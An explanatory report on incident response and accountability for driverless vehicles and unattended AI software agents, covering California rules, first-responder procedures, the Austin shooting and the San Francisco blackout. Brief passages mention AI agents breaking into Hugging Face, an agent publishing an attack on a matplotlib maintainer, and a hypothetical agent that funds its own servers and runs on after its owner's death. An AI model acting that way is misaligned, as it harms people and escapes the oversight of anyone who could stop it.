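# Incident Response and Accountability When Autonomous Systems Act With No Human Principal Present

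## What a driver or principal does, and what changes when none is there

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Software agents, which are AI programs that act on outside computer systems, write code and send messages while the people who started them do something else. Such a system normally has a principal, the person or organization on whose behalf it acts and who has the authority to direct or stop it. Incident response means stopping the system when it causes trouble, finding the principal and limiting the damage. Accountability means establishing afterwards what happened, penalizing whoever was at fault and deciding who pays. The usual procedures for both rely on a human being present.

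Early on Saturday, September 27, 2025, police on a drunk-driving patrol in San Bruno, California, saw a car make an illegal U-turn, pulled it over and found nobody behind the wheel. The car was a robotaxi run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The officers had no driver to cite, and they wrote no ticket because, as Newsday (2025) reported, their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". They notified the company, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

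A human driver serves six functions in an incident. The driver can prove their identity with a licence and take orders, including unspoken ones. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that drivers recognize uniforms, hand gestures, flashing lights and barricades, and work out much of the rest through eye contact. The driver can also move the car and explain what happened. An officer can ticket the driver, and anyone the car has hurt can sue the driver.

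Two of these jobs went undone in San Francisco on a single day in November 2026. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, described one Waymo car that tried to get around highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 and another that drove through the city with a parking ticket stuck to its windshield. Most human drivers would have taken the patrol cars as an order to stay back, and would have removed the ticket. Leaving a ticket on a car with no driver does not necessarily notify anyone who can pay it.

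### California's substitutes for a driver

California has written the most detailed rules for replacing these functions, in a statute and regulations that work together. The legislature first allowed autonomous vehicles on public roads in 2012, for testing with a driver. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) followed with testing rules in 2014 and rules for cars without a driver in April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials then led to Assembly Bill 1777, which became law on September 27, 2024, according to the bill history in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024). Its section on emergency phone lines, voice links and emergency geofencing directives (official messages requiring a company to keep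 its vehicles out of a marked area) began to apply on July 1, 2026, according to the California Legislature's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024). The DMV had meanwhile circulated draft regulations in August 2024, formally proposed them in April 2025 and revised them twice after public comment. It adopted them on April 28, 2026, with some provisions taking effect immediately and others later, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

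From July 1, 2026, police officers in California can issue a notice of noncompliance, which tells a manufacturer in writing that its driverless vehicle appears to have broken a traffic law. The regulation, in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, reads "Commencing July 1, 2026", and California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to manufacturers, gives the same date. The California State Assembly paper has officers issuing notices from January 1, 2026, which cannot be right, because under AB 1777 the notice provision could not take effect until the DMV issued regulations on it, and the DMV did not finish those until late April. Some of the confusion may come from the statute, which took effect on January 1, 2025 but only "conditionally", according to the legislative history attached to the California Legislature's *California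 § 38752* (2024). The San Bruno officers made their stop about nine months too early to use the new form.

The table lists the six functions alongside the substitutes in AB 1777 and the DMV's testing regulations. Some requirements differ for heavy trucks.

| Function | What a driver does | California's substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Shows a licence, registration and insurance | A process for displaying or communicating owner or operator information |
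| Taking orders | Watches and listens | A phone line and an in-car voice link, each reaching remote staff within 30 seconds |
| Moving the car | Drives it away | Remote staff who can immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs |
| Account of events | Answers questions | Sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, which the manufacturer must preserve for three years |
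| Someone to ticket | Accepts a citation | A notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer |
| Someone to sue | Answers in court, usually with an insurer | The manufacturer's proof that it can pay $5 million in judgments |

Some of these replacements are weaker than others. The recording requirement applies to collisions, so it would not cover a car that blocks a fire engine without touching it. The DMV can ask for more after a notice of noncompliance, including audio and video of the traffic stop, but the officer at the roadside still has no witness to question. One person used to do all six jobs, but now the employee who answers the phone, the employee who can move the car and the office that receives the notice may be in different places.

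### Inside a driverless operation

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving throughout a trip, within set conditions. Driving here means steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, planning maneuvers and signaling. It does not include choosing the destination, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving. The set conditions, called the operational design domain, include the kinds of road, times of day and weather for which the manufacturer designed the system. To test without anyone in the driver's seat, a manufacturer must certify to the California DMV that its technology meets Level 4 or Level 5 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At those levels, the system must handle its own failures without a human ready to take over.

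When a part fails or the car reaches the edge of its domain, the system tries to reach a minimal risk condition. The DMV defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Tandon and colleagues argue that this definition assumes that less motion means less risk and that everyone else on the road will adapt to a stationary car. That is reasonable for a failed sensor on a quiet street, but it did not hold in Austin, Texas, in 2026, when a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting. The robotaxi hit nobody, but it obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until responders steered the robotaxi out of the way by hand. Tandon and colleagues work from news reports and public hearings, so they cannot show how often this happens, but a few cases are enough to show that a stop can satisfy the crash-based definition and still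 do harm.

California has a separate term, "immobilization", for a stop in an active travel lane after which someone must retrieve the vehicle or a human must drive it, either at the scene or remotely. A car that has pulled over to the curb has reached a minimal risk condition without being immobilized, but one that stops in the middle of the lane because it cannot continue may meet both definitions.

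The rules classify people who help remotely by what they do. A remote driver steers, brakes, accelerates or shifts gears in real time. A remote assistant gives the driving system information or advice, sets it a new goal, or alerts it to the need to fall back to a minimal risk condition. Waymo says it employs only assistants. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they answer requests from the driving system, which may reject their advice, and do not monitor cars continuously. About 70 were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. A smaller group among them, the US-based Event Response Team, deals with emergency responders, and only that team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

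Other companies set different limits on what remote staff can do. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has no remote driving, and a truck should perform a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if no assistant answers its request, as Aurora executive Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. Tesla's remote staff can take control and drive at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which covers seven companies.

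The distinction between advising and driving is less clear than the companies suggest. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. California's testing rules also require that an assistant be able to immobilize the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop in its path, which goes beyond giving advice. People outside the industry don't know how much the cars depend on these assistants, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often remote staff intervene.

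The company or person responsible for the car could be its manufacturer, fleet operator or owner. The manufacturer develops the automated driving system and holds the California permit; it may have built the whole car or installed its technology in another company's. The fleet operator dispatches, monitors and maintains the vehicles. The owner holds the registration. In today's robotaxi services, one company often fills all three roles, so the distinction is easy to overlook.

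Identifying the operator will get harder if people buy or lease driverless cars. Under California's statute, when nobody sits in the driver's seat, the "operator" is whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". For a robotaxi, that is presumably the company. If a family sends its leased car to collect a child from school, the operator seems to be the family, though the manufacturer still holds the permit and must keep the emergency phone line staffed. The DMV has begun to prepare for this by adding the term "end user" to its regulations, meaning an owner or lessee who is not the manufacturer. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department added the term after stakeholder comments.

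### Software agents and the parties around them

An unattended software agent is an AI program that acts on outside systems while no human is watching it. The same program counts as attended when its user reads and approves each step. The deployer is the person or organization that starts the agent and gives it its task and permissions. The deployer is usually the principal. The model vendor supplies the AI model the agent runs on. A hosting company may rent out the computer that runs the agent's program. The platform is the service the agent acts on, such as a code repository, a shop or a social network.

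Each of these parties can do part of what a driver does. The vendor can cut off access to the model, the hosting company can shut down the machine, and the platform can suspend the account. Only the deployer is likely to know what the agent was supposed to be doing. The platform sees the harmful act but may know only the username behind it. If the deployer runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer, the vendor cannot cut off access and no hosting company is involved. Filling one of these four roles does not by itself give a party the permit, staffed phone line or $5 million in insurance that a California manufacturer must have.

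When no driver or principal is there, an addressable party is missing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls an entity addressable if others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear the consequences of its obligations. Humans are addressable through their bodies, names and government papers, and corporations through their registrations, headquarters and designated agents. A robotaxi can be addressed through the company on its permit, but a software agent may have no person or company through which it can be addressed.

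### Four kinds of absence

When a vehicle has no driver, or nobody is watching an agent, the principal may be remote but reachable, reachable too slowly, unidentified, or no longer paying attention. These situations need largely different remedies. More phone staff will fix slow responses, for example, but will not help someone who does not know which number to call.

San Bruno is the mild case because Waymo, though remote, could be reached. The officers knew whose car it was and notified the company, but they had no person to cite. The closest software parallel is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone who knew whose agents they were had a company to contact.

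A principal can have a published number and still take too long to reach. During the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, one dispatcher who called Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly paper. How long is too long depends on the incident. Tandon and colleagues note that first responders make decisions within seconds, so even a call that connects delays them. With software, a deployer might start an agent in the evening and not read its messages until breakfast. The agent could then act all night before the deployer learned of a problem, even if the deployer's contact details were correct.

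It is usually clear who a robotaxi's principal is. Before a test vehicle goes on the road in California, its manufacturer must give the state's DMV the identification number, licence plate and software version. Software agents need no equivalent of a licence plate. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, and the maintainer did not know who had deployed the agent. Leibo and colleagues write that an agent may also rely on open-source code from contributors all over the world, so that even a full list of contributors would not single out a responsible party.

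Finally, the principal may have stopped attending to the system altogether. The closest example among vehicles is Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that lost its California driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. General Motors later stopped funding it, and the passenger service never came back. A robotaxi fleet needs charging, repairs and a valid permit, so it probably could not run for long without its company. Software has fewer such needs. In a thought experiment, Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs, runs for years after its owner's death and then harms someone. They compare the situation to that of a ship whose owner is out of reach, where a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay a claim. Even without earnings, an ordinary agent could keep running for a while on a prepaid account and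 a password that nobody revokes.

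## How responders approach, stop and move a driverless vehicle

A police officer or paramedic who finds a driverless vehicle in the way has to work out how to stop, enter and move it. Companies publish instructions for this, usually called first responder interaction plans. Responders need them because the controls differ between companies and don't work like those of an ordinary car. In a Waymo, for example, the gear selector does nothing until Waymo's staff release it.

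Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) covers its electric Jaguar I-PACE in detail, including which battery cables to cut. Kodiak's *First Responder Interaction Plan* covers driverless trucks in 13 pages. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Texas First Responder Guide for Interactions with Automated Vehicles (AVs)* (2025), written by researchers at Texas A&M, is more general. It covers 19 scenarios and applies to any company's vehicles. It recommends that responders assess the situation, recognize the vehicle as automated and contact the company that runs it. Texas did not require companies to have interaction plans when the guide came out, but it now does under rules described in EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

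The table compares the basic instructions.

| Step | Waymo's car | Kodiak's truck | Texas guide, any vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize it | White body, roof sensors, company name | Branded sensor pods near the mirrors | Compare with a photo guide |
| Check its state | Look for a "P" on the dashboard | Look for flashing amber beacons | Ask the company |
| Approach | Driver's side, to read the "P" | Passenger side, away from traffic | Wait until the company confirms it will not move |
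| Keep it still | Open a door | Phone, or flip a switch on the cab | Phone, or box it in |
| Find the papers | Either front sun visor | Box outside the cab, passenger side | Varies by company |
| Move it | Drive it once staff allow, or use a flatbed | Heavy-duty tow truck, never push | Tow through the company or the department |

### Recognizing the vehicle and reading its state

A Waymo Jaguar is easy to spot by the sensor assembly on its roof and a light display that may show a "W" or the rider's initials. Waymo also runs a model called the Ojai, which has its own guide, so responders can't rely on looking for white Jaguars. Kodiak's trucks are ordinary Kenworth and Peterbilt tractors apart from the sensor pods, so they are probably harder to recognize from behind.

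Many responders struggle with this step, according to Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Identification of Needs and Strategies for First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, a summary of the research behind the Texas guide. Many also do not know the SAE levels of automation. The levels matter because a car at Level 3 or below has a human driver, whom an officer can deal with in the usual way. An officer who mistakes such a car for a robotaxi may waste time looking for a company to call. The opposite mistake is more dangerous because the officer may approach a robotaxi expecting a driver to keep it still. The confusion also causes errors in crash reports.

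Responders next need to establish whether the driving system can still move the vehicle. A Waymo in Park shows a "P" on the instrument panel and a red "P" on the gear control. Its hazard lights are a less reliable sign, because they come on when someone applies the parking brake but also when the car has pulled over or been standing for a while and may still be able to drive off.

On Kodiak's trucks, amber beacons on the sensor pods flash at a different rhythm from the hazard lights to show that the truck is immobilized. On PlusAI's trucks, a flashing amber light on top of the sensor pod means the driving system is engaged, according to the company's *First Responder Interaction Plan*. An officer who had learned Kodiak's signal could therefore walk in front of a PlusAI truck believing that it could not move. The PlusAI truck would normally have stopped for the police by then, but it could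 start moving again.

### Approaching it and keeping it still

The Texas Department of Transportation advises officers making a traffic stop to stay back until the company confirms that the vehicle will not move. In the meantime, they can talk to any passengers over a loudspeaker. A stopped vehicle may move again, as one did in San Francisco in 2022 in an incident listed by Tandon and colleagues. Police had pulled over the driverless car for traveling at night without headlights. When the officer walked away, it moved forward briefly before stopping again with its hazard lights on.

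Waymo designs its cars to remain stationary throughout a traffic stop, but warns that any vehicle can roll and recommends wheel chocks. The car cannot drive itself if a door is open, it is in Park, the parking brake is on or an airbag has deployed. Responders cannot select Park or apply the parking brake while the system is in control, so opening a door is the simplest method that needs no permission. At least one door must then stay open until responders turn the car off or cut its 12-volt power. If someone shuts the last open door out of habit, or to let traffic past, the car may drive away. If the doors are locked, responders have to call Waymo or break a window.

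Kodiak wants responders to phone its command center first. As a backup, they can open a box labeled "Clear to Launch Switch" and turn the switch off, after which the truck cannot drive itself again without the command center's permission. Kodiak tells responders to approach on the passenger side, using the truck as a shield from traffic, but the switch is on the driver's side. If the truck is on a right-hand shoulder and the phone call fails, a responder would have to step out next to moving traffic to reach the switch.

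Other truck companies have their own controls. Bot Auto lists pulling out the parking-brake buttons and putting the truck in neutral. Gatik's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) has a section on an emergency-stop button.

These methods are for vehicles that have already stopped. If a vehicle is still moving through an emergency scene and not responding to commands, the Texas Department of Transportation advises officers to turn on lights and sirens, keep people away, contact the company and try to box the vehicle in. If the danger is immediate and they cannot block the vehicle, they may bump it with a patrol car, because a Level 4 or 5 vehicle should stop after any collision. If a pedestrian is about to be hit and no patrol car is close enough, the department advises making physical contact with the vehicle by any means available.

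Bumping a vehicle to stop it may work better on some than on others. Waymo's car should brake to a full stop after a collision. Kodiak's truck, if the damage is not disabling, should slow down and stop somewhere reasonable, such as the shoulder or a nearby off-ramp. Before stopping, the truck might roll past the people the officer was trying to protect.

### Occupants, documents and power

Responders may not know whether anyone is inside. Waymo tells them to look through the windows and to ask its staff, who can also unlock the doors remotely. Responders should wait for the remote unlocking only if there is time and no sign of smoke, fire or an overheating battery. Otherwise they should break a window.

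If a passenger is unconscious, the car might move and nobody at the company can be reached, the Texas Department of Transportation also suggests that responders touch the car, shout into it that they are dealing with an emergency, and ask the operator to switch off the driving system. This can work only if somebody is listening, and perhaps nobody would be, since Waymo's assistants do not monitor its cars continuously. If shouting fails, the responders break a window and use the mechanical door releases. Unhurt passengers can wait for the company or leave, but officers should first take their statements and contact details, since the passengers may be the only human witnesses.

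Officers also need the registration, because in Texas they address any citation to the registered owner. Waymo keeps a full set of papers at each front sun visor. Kodiak keeps them in a box on the outside of the cab, where an officer can reach them without a key. PlusAI keeps them in the passenger door pocket and the key in a combination lock box. Its support staff give officers the combination by phone, so an officer may not be able to reach the papers if nobody answers. Kodiak uses the same lock box arrangement for the cab keys that turn its truck off.

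Responders cut a driverless vehicle's power mainly in crashes, fires and rescues. A Waymo's start-stop button does not turn the car off while the driving system is engaged, so responders first ask the company to disengage the system. If the button still fails, they can cut two 12-volt cables under the hood and remove a piece of each. To isolate the high-voltage battery, they lift the rear seat and turn a key underneath it. They should never cut the orange cables, which carry high voltage.

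Waymo tells crews to open the hood, trunk and every door before cutting anything, because the trunk holds a second 12-volt battery, which feeds the driving system, and the trunk's electric latch may not open once the power is cut. The car also needs 12-volt power to shift into or out of Park, so responders who only want to clear the lane should leave the power on.

### Moving it

A responder who wants to drive a Waymo calls the company's hotline or presses a button on the steering wheel to start an in-car call with staff. The responder gives a name, and sometimes proof of identity, and asks for manual mode. The responder then checks whether the request has worked by trying to change gear. If the gears do not respond, the driving system still has control.

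Sometimes the company moves the car instead. EMS1's *When there's no driver to talk to* describes a Phoenix stop in which an officer talked by phone to a Waymo representative while the car was moved to clear an intersection. In Dallas, however, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of crews responding to a fatal gas explosion, according to body-camera video reported in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026).

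Waymo recommends towing its cars on a flatbed, because lifting only the front or rear wheels can badly damage them. The key must stay inside the car and the electrical system must stay on. If responders cannot reach Waymo in an emergency, the company accepts that they may move the car by any appropriate means, even though this will probably damage the sensors. Kodiak makes no such exception and tells responders never to push its truck with any vehicle. This may be sensible given the truck's weight, but it leaves responders waiting for a heavy-duty tow truck.

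Occasionally a car gets stuck and a phone call cannot free it. In October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin and backed over a hose. When the hose filled with water, the car could not get off it, Battalion Chief Matt Holmes told city council members, according to the Austin Chronicle.

### The Austin shooting

The best-documented test of these procedures came on March 1, 2026, when a gunman opened fire near a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 others were injured. Much of the official account comes from a joint meeting of two council committees on April 29. The agenda, City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026), lists speakers from the ambulance service, the police and the fire department.

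The first 911 call about the Austin mass shooting came at 1:58 a.m. Commander Roger Patterson of the ambulance service told the meeting that about eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, the Austin Chronicle reported. The ambulance took another route. A company official told Axios that the car had been on its way to pick up a rider nearby (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026).

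Bystander video shows what happened next, but news outlets described it differently. Axios reported that a police officer talked to the company through the car's speaker system and that, after at least a minute, the car drove into a parking garage. Natario (2026), in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*, wrote that the officer got into the car and told the operator that the car had to move. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that the police later confirmed an officer had driven it manually. The accounts are consistent if the officer got in, asked Waymo's staff for control and then drove to the garage, which is the procedure in Waymo's guide.

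The length of the delay depends on when timing starts. Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the officer took control of the car within a minute and a half of arriving and had moved it within two minutes. Council members also gave a figure of about two minutes in a letter to Waymo, quoted in FOX 26 Houston's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. The police told the April meeting that it took "a few minutes". The car was already blocking the street when the officer reached it, so the blockage lasted longer than the officer's two minutes. The ambulance did not wait for all of that time, but it lost time stopping, turning around and taking the longer route. These accounts do not measure that loss.

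In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, Waymo said that its car had found the road blocked and begun a U-turn. When an ambulance appeared mid-turn, the car "briefly yielded and was assisted by a nearby ...". The U-turn explains why the car was sideways in the street, and a human driver might have ended up there too. But a human could have finished the turn or backed up when the ambulance arrived, without an officer getting into the car.

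A second blockage a few minutes later received less attention but may have been worse. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos were lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police waved the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. Holmes said the cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. Police Lieutenant William White told the same meeting that driverless cars in Austin had struggled with human traffic control since July 2023 and followed traffic signals more than they followed officers.

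Asked about the car in the video soon after the shooting, the city's ambulance chief, Robert Luckritz, said he did not believe the incident had affected any patient's outcome, FOX 7 Austin reported. City officials repeated in April that the Nueces Street blockage had not affected care, but the Austin Chronicle reported no similar assurance about the cars at Guadalupe. Council members also complained that Waymo had been slow to keep its cars out of the area. Waymo said it set up avoidance zones as soon as the city told it of an incident and enlarged them as it learned more.

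By July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, had identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with responders. It demanded a solution from the companies (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

### What responders want

Researchers at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute interviewed people in the field and held a two-day summit with responders, companies and government agencies. They reported that responders preferred standardized training and procedures to company-specific ones. Responders also wanted a manual override and a clear sign, such as an external light, of whether the driving system was on. The summary does not give the number who held each view, but the documents support a common procedure, because an officer should not have to remember which company's amber light means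 that a truck is safe.

A better manual also cannot make companies respond. Several companies operating in Texas did not answer the researchers' requests for information, although contacting the company is one of the guide's basic steps.

The main industry attempt at a standard comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC). SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for First Responder Interactions* (2024) revises a document first published in 2020 and applies to Level 4 and 5 vehicles in managed fleets. It classifies interactions as direct, indirect or informational. Waymo's guide uses these categories, so an employee who comes to the scene interacts with responders directly, and one who helps from a remote center interacts with them indirectly. The 2024 revision also ranks its scenarios by severity of risk and turns one table into a checklist.

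The consortium makes 36 recommendations on what developers should put in a common plan format, according to the trade publication Government Fleet. It also recommends that every developer share a plan with responders. A common format would help an officer find the right page quickly, but it would not by itself make the vehicles work alike. Kodiak and PlusAI, for example, could describe their opposite signals under the same heading.

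Government requirements for these plans also vary. *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025), the full report of the Texas project, has an appendix on the standards of 13 states and the European Union.

California's new rules require a manufacturer's plan to explain how responders should interact with the vehicle in emergencies and traffic enforcement, including how to remove it from the road, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers must also support responder training. The California DMV requires them to update their plans every year and give responders access to a manual override. The state's rules let remote staff authorize an official to move the car. Waymo's system seems to comply, since an officer drives only after a staff member agrees.

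Responders need to be able to get a company's plan at the roadside. In *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024), Culver City Police Department told officers that Waymo's guidebook was in the watch commander's office. Stickers on the vehicles partly solve this problem. Scanning the code on a Kodiak window opens the company's plan, and scanning the one on a Waymo connects the responder to its hotline.

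### Who should control the override

A manual override can mean the power to stop a vehicle or the power to drive it. Companies have already given responders much of the power to stop one. Anyone who can open a Waymo's door can keep it from driving itself, and anyone who can reach the switch on a stopped Kodiak truck can immobilize it. But driving a Waymo manually requires the company's consent, which is a problem when the car is already stationary and in the way.

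The main argument for letting any responder drive the car is speed. Calling remote staff takes time and, as Tandon and colleagues add, gives responders extra steps to coordinate. Calling also works only if the company answers. On Nueces Street the company evidently answered, and clearing the road still took about two minutes. If phone lines were as busy as they were in the San Francisco blackout, an officer who needed permission to drive could wait far longer.

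The argument for company control is security. A button that works without any check will also work for a thief, or for someone who wants to drive off with a passenger inside. A code or key would be safer, but tens of thousands of responders would need it, and it would probably leak. Waymo's staff can ask callers to verify their identity, and Kodiak asks for a name, agency and badge number. These checks take time, but they let the company refuse an impostor.

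The blockage at Guadalupe shows a limit of the override that has little to do with security. Moving five cars by hand during a mass shooting takes five responders, or one responder making five trips. A remote operator who could send all five away with one instruction would be more useful. Council members had already objected to officers leaving other duties to move even one car.

A compromise would keep the company's identity check but put a time limit on it. If nobody answered within California's 30-second limit, the car could let whoever was in the driver's seat move it a short distance at walking pace. That would clear a lane but be of little use to a thief. It would need testing, particularly for ways to deliberately block the call, but it seems better than making an ambulance wait while a responder is on hold. The present system is fairly new. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a transportation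 safety group, told the Texas Tribune that four years earlier a police officer could not have got into the car and moved it.

### Training

Waymo says on its *First Responders* page that it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person, from over 150 agencies. The company and the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, have since added a free online course. According to EMS1, its three modules cover how the cars behave, how to approach them, and how to free passengers and disconnect the battery. Participants can take a quiz and download a certificate.

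Preparation was uneven across cities when Waymo expanded in Texas in early 2026. The Texas Tribune found in March that San Antonio's police and fire departments had received training and quick-reference guidance, while Dallas was still working out its procedures.

There is no published evidence that training shortens delays or prevents harm. Waymo's figure is the number of people trained, and nobody appears to have compared response times at trained and untrained agencies. Results were mixed in Austin, which had trained its responders. The officer on Nueces Street followed the procedure and cleared the road in about two minutes, which an untrained officer might not have managed. At Guadalupe, responders spent several minutes on hand signals before contacting the company. With better training they might have called sooner, but only Waymo can fix the cars' failure to follow hand signals.

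## How responders reach someone who can control the vehicle

Most ways of moving a driverless car require someone at the company to respond. A dispatcher who hears that a robotaxi is blocking a street calls the company's emergency line and describes the car and its location. An officer at the car can use its voice link instead. The remote worker who answers has to find the right car, see what surrounds it, and then either send the driving system an instruction or release the controls so the officer can move the car.

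### The 30-second rule

The only time limit in California's statute is for answering emergency officials. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, reproduces both the current statute and the 2026 law that amends it. Whenever one of its driverless vehicles is on a public road, a manufacturer must give emergency officials a dedicated telephone line, at no cost to public agencies, and staff it so that a remote human operator answers within 30 seconds. That operator must have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads", which presumably means the company's own vehicles. Each vehicle also needs a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach a remote operator within 30 seconds of making a request. The device requirement exempts commercial trucks of 10,001 pounds or more, so an officer beside one of these trucks may have only the telephone line.

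A recorded greeting does not count as an answer, because the statute requires a human. The statute does not define "situational awareness". Nobody can watch several thousand cars at once, so a worker who can quickly call up any car's position and surroundings would probably qualify.

The operator must be able to immobilize the vehicle, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Because of the word "or", a company might argue that one of these abilities is enough, but immobilizing a car doesn't help when it has already stopped in front of an ambulance. The DMV's regulations partly address this problem by also requiring remote staff to be able to follow responders' instructions, according to the California State Assembly paper.

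The 30-second rule limits only the time a company takes to answer, so a company that answers in 20 seconds and clears the lane 20 minutes later has complied with it.

In February 2026, Waymo's remote staff had little direct power to move a car. The Star reported that some US employees could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles per hour to get out of a travel lane, but had never done so outside training. To clear a lane, staff therefore had to give the driving system advice it would accept or let someone at the scene drive.

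### The San Francisco blackout

Six months before the 30-second rule took effect, a blackout in San Francisco overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff. On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to roughly 30 percent of the city, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). By Sunday morning PG&E had restored power to 110,000 customers, and 21,000 were still without it, Fortune (2025) reported.

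Traffic lights went dark along major streets. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car will sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests arrived close together that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

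One passenger, an AI engineer named Riva, thought the crowds crossing at the dark traffic lights had confused his car. Fortune reported that he tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, gave up because so many other passengers were calling, and got out.

Waymo's fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which cited data the company gave to the California Public Utilities Commission, the agency that authorizes robotaxi passenger services. Some accounts, including SFCTA's, describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the 1,593 figure counts stops, and one car could have stopped several times. It may also include cars caught in the same gridlock as other traffic.

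The city's dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times. Mary Ellen Carroll of the Department of Emergency Management later testified that they spent long periods on hold. They once waited 53 minutes to reach a Waymo representative, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mayor Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally, which most people blocked by a robotaxi could not do, and demanded that the company get its cars off the streets.

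Someone had to retrieve a car manually at least 63 times. First responders moved at least two of these cars themselves. SFCTA also reported that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It resumed service a day later, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). It also began a software update that gives cars information about regional power outages, so they can cross dark intersections with less hesitation.

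By March 2, 2026, when a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing, Waymo had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Its representatives apologized for the disruption and agreed with city officials that companies relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars. But they would not tell the supervisors how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff the company had for each operating car, or when it would have more capacity.

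The supervisors cannot answer their question from Waymo's published figure of about one assistant on duty for every 43 cars, because it counts the whole fleet and the number of cars on the road varies. The ratio of assistants to cars on the road is much better when a third of the fleet is parked than when every car is carrying passengers.

### Why staffing for a normal day fails

A company can have enough remote staff on an ordinary day and far too few in a blackout. Suppose a fleet has 100 vehicles, and each needs two minutes of a worker's time once an hour. That is 200 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 3.3 workers on average. If the company puts five on each shift, most requests get an immediate answer.

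Then the traffic lights fail, and all 100 vehicles send their requests within ten minutes. The total is still 200 minutes of work, but finishing it in ten minutes would take 20 workers. The five on duty need 40 minutes. If they take requests in order, a vehicle that sends its request at the end of the ten minutes waits about 28 minutes before anyone looks at it.

A police dispatcher who joins the same queue waits just as long, but a company can shorten that wait by answering emergency calls first. When five workers are each handling two-minute requests, one becomes free every 24 seconds on average, so the company could usually answer an emergency call within 30 seconds without hiring anyone. It would then be close to complying with California's rule, even while dozens of its cars were still stopped in intersections.

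A real company can draw on workers who normally cover other cities, which helps when only one city has a blackout. But requests in gridlock probably take longer than two minutes each, and Waymo's pool of workers was evidently too small on December 20.

Hiring for the peak is expensive because, in the example, 20 workers would spend about five-sixths of an ordinary shift with nothing to do. It is cheaper to keep the cars from all needing help at once, as Waymo's software update is meant to do. But an update for power outages deals with only one cause of simultaneous requests. An earthquake could cut power, block roads and damage the mobile network. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". Such proof would be a better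 test of a company's preparation than its average response time on a normal day.

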